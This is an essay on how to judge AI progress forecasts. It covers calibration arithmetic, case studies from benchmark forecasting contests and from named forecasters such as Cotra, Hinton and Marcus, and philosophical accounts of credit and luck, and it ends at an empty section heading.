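Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, so bad ones can usually blame a miss on bad luck. A judge can ask whether the outcome fell within the forecaster's stated range, whether she could have had the evidence she neglected, and whether her misses keep going in the same direction.

Forecasters usually state a range in percentiles. If someone puts her 80th percentile for a test score at 60, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the score will be 60 or lower. If she is calibrated, one outcome in five will land above her 80th percentile, so a single result up there is nothing unusual. Five in a row look much worse. If the five quantities are independent, the chance is

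0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. Someone who forecasts five benchmarks for the same date bases them all on her view of how fast AI is improving, and if that view is too cautious, all five scores will come out high together. If a single rate of progress determines all five scores, the chance that they all land above her 80th percentile is the same as the chance that the rate does, which is 1 in 5. In an intermediate case, where the errors follow a bell curve and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 40.

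The same reasoning shows how much five misses should count against her. Suppose she is either calibrated or biased, and that if she is biased, outcomes land above her stated 80th percentile half the time. Five independent misses favour "biased" by (0.5/0.2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 98 to 1. Five misses with a single cause favour it by only 2.5 to 1, the same as one miss. A judge should therefore count the separate causes of the misses rather than the number of questions missed. Misses in separate rounds usually count for more, because the forecaster has seen the earlier result and could have learned from it.

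### The 2021 forecasts of the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

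| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four quantities were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of them about 5% of the time, and somewhat more often if scores on MATH and MMLU tend to rise together.

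The forecasters could partly blame the small prizes, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, gave a 40% chance that the limit had spoiled his MMLU forecast. But he thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. In June 2022, a model reached a score around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

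The size of the 2022 miss was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had published it a day later, the best score at resolution would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But this doesn't excuse the forecasters, because their 2021 forecasts for later years were also far too low. They forecast 21% for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%. For June 2025 they forecast 52%, with a range of roughly 40 to 60%, and Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The first three misses amount to one large error, because a record score never falls and Minerva's was already above the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 (31%). The 2025 forecast was a separate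 miss, because Minerva's score was within its range and only later progress took the best score above it.

It is less clear that anyone in 2021 could have had the missing evidence. Only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had published results on MATH, and nobody had yet tried having a model write out its reasoning or take the most common answer from many attempts. One commenter argued that forecasters should have given a wider range because there were so few results. On another language benchmark, Lambada, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. The commenter thought even a score of 80% on MATH should have been given more than a 5% chance. The commenter admitted to saying this with hindsight, but the Lambada scores were public in 2021. The low median was therefore a reasonable guess, but the range was too narrow.

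Steinhardt had made the same mistake. He was surprised that the forecasters expected over 50% by 2025, and thought researchers in the field would have been even more cautious. One person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

The second round was fairer to judge because everyone had seen the first. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far above their range. Steinhardt had pointed out beforehand that their median of 72.5% seemed too low, since combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. This miss was a bad forecast rather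 than an unlucky one, because the evidence was public and the forecasters had also guessed too low a year earlier.

A Hypermind participant suggested in a comment that the site's display of current scores may have led uninformed forecasters to make lower predictions. This participant had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before it was public, and had stayed out of that question. The other forecasters can't be blamed for not having that score, but they could have seen without it that 72.5% was too low.

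Steinhardt then checked whether his accurate forecasts had come true for the reasons he gave. The best MATH score had risen by about 18 points, and he had listed most of the causes, such as bigger models and better ways of getting them to reason step by step. But he had also made two errors that offset each other. He forgot that a bigger model usually also gets more general training text, which would have made his forecast too low. He also forgot that the next record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva, which would have made his forecast too high. It had far less, at 1.5 billion words and word fragments against Minerva's 26 billion. He called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems right.

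### When base rates fail

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened, along with two ways of combining the forecasts.

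| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if independent | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All four, if one hidden rate drives them | at most 2.3% | at most 8.6% |

The experts' figure for the olympiad was close to Christiano's 8%. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, but if they all depended on one hidden rate, the ratio would be nearer 4 to 1. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since all four outcomes came from improvements in language models. Even so, the superforecasters did badly. The experts did about as well as someone who gives an event a one-in-four chance and then sees it happen,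 which is fairly ordinary bad luck.

The olympiad question exaggerates the pattern a little, because forecasters had to predict the year in which AI would win gold. Such a question can resolve early only if the event comes early, so the first ones to resolve will tend to be those where forecasters predicted too late a date. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they were about scores on a fixed date.

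Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates. They start from how often similar events have happened or how fast similar quantities have changed, and depart from that only for good reason. This was a sound approach for the tournament as a whole. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

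Departing from the base rate could also lead to bad forecasts. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, respectively, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Someone who had learned from the AI questions to expect faster progress everywhere would have done even worse on these questions.

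In 2021, AI was probably an unusual case that sound reasoning couldn't have anticipated. MATH was new, so there was no trend to extend, and a forecast of no change would have been right for almost a year. By late 2022 this defence is much weaker. In the first stage of the tournament, around July, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. They may not have had time to notice that result. In the final stage, around October, at least one participant cited Steinhardt's results and took them as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters raised their forecasts but still gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that models reached. They had already seen that the MATH score could jump by 43 points in a day, so the base rate for slow-moving quantities was the wrong one to keep using.

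The pattern has continued in the institute's newer panel, a monthly survey of experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already solved 33%.

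The test is very coarse, which makes the apparent five-year error in the forecast hard to judge. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert had in effect forecast that a model would soon solve two problems instead of one, and each further problem adds nearly seven percentage points. The forecast was still too low, particularly for 2030, but five problems out of 15 is weak evidence of how far off it was. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

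In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median with more than seven months to go, and a small further improvement would exceed the other two. METR's chart had shown rapid growth for over a year, so a lack of evidence doesn't excuse these forecasts.

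### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who expected AI to advance quickly have also made mistakes, both overestimating and underestimating progress. In late 2024, 421 people gave the website AI Digest their forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

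| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
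| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the group's benchmark medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so the direction test shows no strong bias on benchmarks. The group's members came to AI after years of fast progress and had mostly learned the lesson that the 2021 forecasters had missed.

Cybench was the worst of the benchmark misses. Some of the few dozen people who gave reasons said the test looked hard, but they didn't extend its existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because they feared scrutiny. The first reason was poor, since anyone could have looked at the trend. The guess about companies' incentives was reasonable but wrong.

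The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and an error in the survey caused about half of the miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times the correct one, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. The part of the miss caused by the survey was bad luck for anyone who trusted its figure. Epoch AI found that many respondents had reasoned from revenue doubling or tripling each year, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

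The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate. A judge should be more lenient, because a single event happening after the respondents gave it a 30% chance is little evidence that they misjudged the risk.

### Cotra's yearly forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, came third out of the 421. In January 2026, she reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model, a week after she registered her forecast. She did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings but overestimated public concern about AI.

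She forecast revenue of $17 billion, and the result was about $30.5 billion. The question asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, and at first she thought she had misread it as asking for total revenue in 2025, which had turned out to be very close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure in the survey by a growth rate. She deserves some credit for rejecting the first explanation, because it would have made her almost exactly right about a different question.

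In the same post she made forecasts for 2026, including one for METR's 50% time horizon. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40, and she thought METR might be unable to measure the true value by then. She started from METR's trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and added a few hours because recent progress seemed faster.

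By early March, Cotra had withdrawn her 24-hour forecast as too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. On at least some attempts, it had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that after ten more months of such progress, AI agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

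The evidence for a faster rate, METR's tentative doubling time of three to five months, was available when she made the first forecast. Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the end of 2026, and over that period a doubling time of five months leads to about 30 hours, four months to about 47 and three months to about 100. Her median of 24 hours was below all of these, and her 80th percentile of 40 hours was below the middle one. The median was defensible, because the faster growth might not have lasted. Giving only a 20% chance to anything above 40 hours is harder to defend, because the recent rate would lead there if it continued. As with MATH in 2021, the range was a bigger mistake than the central estimate.

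Cotra deserves credit for revising quickly and in public, but the January forecast is still the one to judge. It won't formally be a miss until METR reports a figure for the end of the year.

She also forecast whether AI would be able to do ten particular tasks by the end of 2026, giving five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. In August, in *hurtling through 2026*, she checked these forecasts with the help of two AI models.

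| Subject | Task at about 80% | By mid-August | Task at about 20% | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
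| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The counts alone don't show such a large error. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, four from the easier column and one from the harder. After seven months it had completed three, or four counting the mathematics paper, which she thought AI had achieved "in spirit". AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that the systems could write up the work properly. This progress was perhaps slightly ahead of schedule. She also noted that she had chosen tasks that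 were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

Her median revenue forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, and her 80th percentile was $300 billion. In July, Wiblin said that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. If he is right, her median will be too low for the second year in a row. But this time the result will be within her range, and she had no obvious reason to expect faster growth than in 2025.

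### Hinton on radiologists

Some well-known misses came from expecting too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, because a program could get much more experience. He added that it might take ten.

Programs have since matched radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as detecting a particular abnormality in a scan, and American regulators have cleared hundreds of them. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

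His stated reason has held up fairly well for the claim it supports. Neural networks did improve by training on more images than any person could look at, although they often do worse on scans from a hospital that didn't supply their training data. But the advice to stop training radiologists also assumes that reading images is almost the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scans to take, carry out procedures, discuss cases with other doctors and answer for mistakes. Anyone could have learned this from a radiologist in 2016, so the miss wasn't bad luck. Calling the forecast "completely obvious" also makes bad luck a weak excuse, because he can't later claim to have allowed for a 20% chance of being wrong.

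His claim to have been right about the direction can hardly be proved wrong, because any later decline in the number of radiologists would confirm it. A judge can test his advice, however, and hospitals that had followed it in 2016 would have been badly short of radiologists ten years later.

### Marcus on the wall

Gary Marcus opened *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022) with Hinton's remark about radiologists, then argued against relying on ever larger neural networks. He argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as understanding, and that they are observed regularities rather than laws of nature, so they might stop holding. He added that larger models had not become reliably truthful. He thought progress required hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in ordinary computer programs.

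Less than four months later, Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. It was a neural network with more training on mathematical text, so a reader of the title would not have expected this kind of progress. Wiblin observes that since 2022 people have kept predicting, for various reasons, that AI was about to hit a wall, and that it never did. These predictions came in separate years, after earlier ones had failed, so one piece of bad luck can't explain all the misses.

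Marcus has defended himself by saying he never claimed progress would stop. Two years after the 2022 essay, he argued that the problems he had named, such as invented facts and unreliable reasoning, all remained. The essay gives this defence some support, because it discusses those problems at length. But "wall" is an odd word for persistent faults in something that keeps improving. The essay gave no date, measure or probability, so a judge can't say how far the results fell from his forecast and can only grade the broad and narrow readings separately.

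The narrow reading has held up quite well, since models still make things up, though less often. The warning that scaling might stop producing gains has a mixed record. After the turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning in late 2024, Marcus can fairly say that bigger pre-training runs were no longer enough. But bigger runs may still work, since one could explain the jump that Mythos made.

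Marcus also cites as support recent systems that let a language model run code or check its proofs with a program, because he regards them as hybrids of the kind he called for. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which earned a silver-medal score at the olympiad in 2024, fit his description well, but the language models that earned gold-medal scores in 2025 don't. On the evidence so far, explicit symbols often help neural networks, but his stronger claim, that neural networks couldn't make real progress in reasoning without them, was wrong.

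## Deciding what credit a hit or a miss deserves

Hinton and Marcus both answered their critics by pointing to something they had got right. How much this helps them depends on what a judge gives credit for. Deciding that is the sixth and last step in judging a forecast, after checking the claim, the premises, the route, the variants and the number of rivals. Some thoughtful people count only the result, while others ask whether it came from the forecaster's skill, whether she had any control over it, or whether she judged well on the evidence available at the time.

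### Counting only results

People want forecasts so they can know what will happen. A company deciding today how many data centres it will need in 2028 gains nothing from a careful argument for the wrong number. Results are also hard to fake. Anyone can attach respectable reasons to a guess, and a judge who marks reasons will probably favour the ones she already believes. She has much less room for bias when she scores a probability against an outcome.

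Luck is also less of a problem for this view when there are many forecasts to judge, because it evens out. Suppose one forecaster is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and another tosses a coin. Over 100 questions, the coin-tosser's score will typically be within 5 percentage points of 50%, so a judge can usually tell the two apart. Over five questions, the typical deviation is 22 points, which is too large for her to do so reliably. Weather forecasters make hundreds of comparable forecasts a year, so people can judge whom to trust without reading their reasons.

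Counting hits and misses would probably be the best way to judge AI forecasters if their records were long enough, but they aren't yet. A good record on other subjects doesn't make up for this, as the superforecasters showed when they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold. With only three or four results, a judge has to look at how each one came about.

### Success that comes from skill

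Ernest Sosa uses the example of an archer to explain credit. As Greene sets out in *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, Sosa calls a shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Suppose the archer shoots well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and a second blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa (2009) adds in *Knowing full well* that this shot still shows the archer's competence, because the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would normally have taken it to the bull's-eye. But that competence doesn't explain why the arrow hit. A belief can likewise be true, competent, or true because competent, and Sosa counts only the last kind as knowledge.

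People who extrapolated AI progress through 2024 were in a position like the archer's, with reinforcement learning as the second gust. It is hard to say whether reinforcement learning made them lucky.

*Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (Greco 2004) extends the idea to credit of every kind. Greco draws on Joel Feinberg's work on blame, in which blaming someone means calling her an important cause of what happened. For Greco, a person deserves credit for an action only if it has value of the relevant kind, it is hers, and her character or abilities in that area are an important part of what brought it about. He imagines the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. running for the wall, leaping and making a diving catch. He then imagines that Griffey instead trips and falls on his face, and the ball bounces off his head and drops into his glove. Both catches deny the home team the same winning hit,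 but Griffey deserves credit only for the first.

Any result has many causes, so this account needs a way to pick the important ones. Greco says we pick out whatever is abnormal or matters for our purposes. Sparks explain a fire in most places, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. When New York's crime rate fell, the police credited good policing, the mayor credited his social policies and his opponents credited the economy. In another of Greco's examples, a gambler tells his wife that he knew the horse would win, and she answers that he nearly threw away the rent money. His gambling friends accept the same claim because they take luck for granted and compare only skill.

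This describes fairly well how people argue about AI forecasts, but it is an awkward basis for judging the forecasts. In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs (2008) objects that the rules for picking out important causes are as hard to explain as knowledge itself, and that they change with people's interests. Greco thinks our interests are stable enough. In AI they probably aren't, since people who build the systems and people who distrust them have different ideas of what needs explaining. In 2012 Greco replaced this version of his account with one that asks whether a person's abilities contributed to her success in a way that people could regularly rely on. That question suits forecasts much better, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking.

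Greene raises a different objection to the account, using a hand of poker. Annie Duke, an expert player, correctly reads her opponent as weak and calls his bet with two cards to come and a better than 95% chance of winning. The first card, the king of spades, cuts her chance to 7%, but the second, an ace, saves her. Greene concludes that she won by skill, just as she would have if two harmless cards had come, although the case resembles the two gusts and most people would call it luck. When she called the bet, her 95% already included the hands in which an ace rescues her from the king. If she had called believing she couldn't lose, the ace would have been luck.

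He then changes the archer's case to match. The archer shoots down a tunnel with two fans, each of which has a 10% chance of switching on and blowing the arrow sideways. The archer aims straight because there is an 81% chance that neither fan will start and a 1% chance that both will start and cancel each other out. If both start, his hit still comes from skill, because he had included that 1% in his 82% chance of a hit.

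On this view, a success is lucky if the forecaster hadn't allowed for the way it came about. Someone who expected AI progress to continue because bigger pre-training runs would keep producing gains was lucky in 2024, but someone who expected it to continue because another source of progress usually takes over when one runs out wasn't lucky, even if she couldn't have named reinforcement learning as the next one.

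Greene leaves open how seriously a person must have taken a possibility. A permissive rule requires only that she considered it, while a stricter one excludes possibilities that were too unlikely to have played a part in her decision. Forecasters can avoid the question by giving probabilities for how an outcome might come about as well as for the outcome itself. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve one of the hardest problems or show real creativity. It deserves more credit than someone who never thought of the possibility, and less than someone who had put it at 30%.

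Skill also includes judging which attempts are worth making. In 3:16's *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa contrasts archers in competitions, who have little choice about their shots, with hunters, who must decide which shots to take. He thinks a performer deserves full credit only if they also assessed the risk of failure well. Forecasters make similar choices when they pick a question and decide how wide a range to give. The 2021 forecasters of the MATH benchmark gave a reasonable median, but their range was too narrow because they misjudged how hard the result was to predict.

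### Control, and the stranger in Chicago

Riggs connects credit to luck by holding that the more a result is a matter of luck for someone, the less it is attributable to her. He understands luck as a lack of control. As Church and Hartman summarise his definition in *Luck*, an event is lucky for a person if it is good or bad for her, she did not bring it about skilfully and intentionally, and she did not exploit it for her own purposes.

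A correct forecast can be more than luck even though the forecaster doesn't control the event. A farmer who plans her day around the sunrise exploits something she doesn't control, and a forecaster can exploit a steady fall in the price of chips in the same way. She does need some control over her own chance of being right. The definition also explains why an executive gets no credit as a forecaster if he predicts that his company will release a model in June and then orders the release, because the result is attributable to him as a manager.

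Riggs uses "credit" in a weaker sense than most people do, to mean that a success is attributable to someone, whether or not it deserves praise. A chess grandmaster who beats a nine-year-old beginner gets credit in this sense but no praise, and so does a forecaster who predicts that next year's chips will be faster than this year's. Riggs also points out that a good driver's trained reflexes are her own even though she doesn't think about them. Similarly, a forecaster's hits can be her own even if they come from a feel for the subject that she can't turn into a list of premises. A judge who can't check her reasons will need a longer record before believing that the hits are hers.

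Lackey (2007), in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken. In her example, Morris arrives at a train station in Chicago and asks the first adult he meets for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger, who knows the city well, says it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but if anyone deserves credit for his being right, it's the stranger. Any idea of credit strict enough to exclude Smith, with his lucky belief about Barcelona, will also exclude Morris.

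Riggs replies by separating praise from attribution. Morris deserves no praise, but his true belief may still be attributable to him. In a later paper, Lackey considered the replies to her argument and concluded that none succeeds. Her objection seems strong against the claim that all knowledge earns credit. It is much weaker against giving credit for forecasts, because a judge of forecasts only needs to know whom to ask for directions tomorrow, and she can choose the stranger without deciding whether Morris knows.

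Many people who hold a view about when general AI will come are in Morris's position. Someone who read Kokotajlo's 2021 story, found it convincing and repeated it will have been right about many things. She deserves some credit for picking a reliable source from among many. The rest belongs to Kokotajlo, and giving it to both of them would count one forecast twice.

### Skill and safety as separate marks

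For Pritchard, knowledge needs both skill and the absence of luck, and neither guarantees the other. The helpful demon who rearranges the facts to suit someone's beliefs removes the luck without adding any skill. An example from Christoph Kelp involves skill but also luck. A demon wants Chris to believe that it is 8.22 when he comes downstairs, and will reset the clock if necessary. Chris happens to come down at 8.22 and reads the time from an accurate clock, so the demon does nothing. Pritchard accepts that Chris's success is as much his own achievement as on any other morning. But he denies that Chris knows the time, because Chris could so easily have been wrong that he might as well have been reading a stopped clock.

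Philosophers who define knowledge as success through ability can say that Chris knows. Pritchard objects that they must then accept that someone can know something despite a high risk of error. A judge of forecasts, though, can give both marks without deciding whether the forecaster had knowledge.

Cotra's premise about spending is a good example. If the timing of the money depended on the accident of ChatGPT's launch, the premise was much less safe than it looks now. Even then, she was right for her own reason, as Chris was, whereas something came between John Lock's reason and the truth. She deserves praise for that achievement, but safety matters more when somebody wants to use the same kind of reasoning to forecast the next surge in spending.

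### Giving credit for a sound miss

Sosa, Greco and Riggs developed their views to explain the credit due for success. Those views offer little help in judging a forecaster who reasoned well but was wrong, beyond calling her forecast adroit, or skillful. Judging her forecast by the evidence available when she made it gives her full credit. A forecaster can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet, so the outcome shouldn't affect her grade.

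Church and Hartman describe a puzzle about moral luck that supports this. Two drunk drivers drive equally badly, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Most people feel that the two deserve the same blame, yet they blame the killer more. Hartman argues that the killer deserves more. Even if he is right about blame, someone choosing a chauffeur has no reason to prefer either driver. Forecasters who reason equally well can also get different results by luck. A one-day delay to Minerva's results would have reversed the first verdict on the 2021 MATH forecast without changing anyone's reasoning.

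"The evidence available" has to include evidence that the forecaster could easily have obtained. Otherwise forecasters could avoid blame by not learning about their subject. Hinton, for example, could excuse his forecast about radiologists by saying he had never asked a radiologist what the job involves.

A more serious objection is that this view lets anyone explain away a failure. Any forecaster who misses can say she reasoned well but was unlucky, and can always find some part of her argument that held up. Greco notices the same habit in sport, where losers talk about luck and winners about ability. If judges accept such excuses, forecasters will never have to change their minds.

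A record from before the outcome partly answers this charge, because the forecaster can then appeal only to reasons she gave at the time. Her stated probabilities also limit how often she can blame bad luck. If she makes ten independent forecasts at 80% each, she should expect about two misses. The chance of four or more is about 12%, so she can reasonably blame four on luck. The chance of six or more is under 1%, so that excuse would be hard to believe. Finally, the same rule has to apply to her hits, though few people ask for that. If she wants credit for a sound forecast that failed, she has to give up credit for an unsound one that came true.

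People who judge forecasts by results have one point that these replies don't address. A judge never sees everything the forecaster saw, and she can be wrong about whether an argument was sound. A miss is therefore always some evidence that the argument had a fault nobody has found. It should slightly reduce the forecaster's credit even when the argument seems sound.

### Forecast, premise, method and forecaster

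Much of this disagreement disappears once a judge asks what the credit is for. It can go to the forecast (the claim about what will happen and when), to one premise in the argument, to the method, which somebody could apply to other questions, or to the forecaster, who may use many methods.

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* needs separate verdicts on its date, its premises, its method and Cotra's skill as a forecaster. Her median date of about 2050 hasn't resolved. Her premise about spending held up, but her premise about algorithmic progress was badly wrong. Her method, which compares the growth of effective compute with the amount needed, has held up better than the numbers she put into it, though nobody has tested its estimate of the amount needed. Cotra has done well as a forecaster, coming third out of 421 people in forecasting the AI progress of 2025. Commentators disagreed about the report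 less than they seemed to, because they were judging different parts of it. Alexander was judging its premises when he wrote that it had mostly held up, the LessWrong reply that called it a bad forecast was about its dates, and Karnofsky was defending it as a tool.

Several other disputes have the same shape.

| Dispute | What the critics judge | What the defenders judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton on radiologists | The forecast: hospitals hired more of them | A premise: networks can learn from more images than any person could see |
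| Marcus on the wall | The forecast: scores kept rising | A premise: models still make things up |
| Kurzweil's 2029 | The forecaster: about half of his predictions for 2009 failed | The forecast: many specialists now give similar dates |
| AI 2027 | The method: a formula that hardly used its data | The forecast: the world followed the scenario fairly closely in 2025 |
| The two fencing bouts | The forecast: she said she would win, and didn't win by scoring | The forecaster: 14 straight touches show that she judged her ability well |

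Some disputes really are about one premise. titotal and Lifland disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Separating the things that can deserve credit can't settle that question, but it does show where to look for evidence.

### Five cases under four views

None of these philosophers writes about AI forecasts, so the verdicts below extend their views to cases they didn't have in mind. Few of the verdicts are a plain yes or no. Rachel McKinnon, whose chapter Church and Hartman summarise, argues that success in matters of belief always comes from both skill and luck, and the cases support her view.

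| Forecast | Result only | Skill | Control | Evidence at the time | Where the views part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2007: a champion Go machine within ten years (hit) | Full credit | Little; exhaustive search didn't win | Little; he exploited faster chips but not the change that mattered most | Some; his case for hardware was better than his case against selective search | Result against the other three |
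| Experts before AlphaGo: at least ten more years (miss) | None | None for success, though the estimate may have been skilful | Little blame; they had no hold on the new method | Nearly full | Evidence against result |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least 16% for olympiad gold by 2025 (it happened) | One bit more than Christiano | Some, but he named no technique | Some; he meant to bet on surprises, and one came | About level with Christiano, as both had thin evidence | Mainly over how much |
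| Kokotajlo, 2021: useful AI assistants in 2026 (hit) | Full credit | Most; right about the kind of training, wrong about games | Most, except for the exact year | High; he worked from steps that were already visible | Hardly at all |
| Hinton, 2016: no more need to train radiologists (miss) | None | None; his skill was in networks, not hospital work | Full blame; he could have asked a radiologist | None | Not at all |

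The choice of view matters most in Hsu's case. Someone in 2007 deciding whether to expect a champion Go machine by 2017 would have done well to believe him, and a judge who counts results can fairly insist on that. But the skill view is the better guide to whether to use his method on the next board game, or on a different kind of problem, because following it would have meant buying a great many chips and searching a great many positions.

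The Go experts are the only case in which the evidence view disagrees with nearly all the others. But a judge who holds that view will still give the experts a lower grade if they should, in the judge's opinion, have allowed more for a new method. So the argument about them is more about what the evidence in 2015 supported than about what credit is.

Judging by skill and judging by control lead to nearly the same verdict in every row. The verdicts differ only when someone can influence the outcome, as the executive does with his June release. Such cases may become more common, because the people who publish AI forecasts increasingly work at, or advise, the companies that decide how fast to build.

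### Whom to trust next

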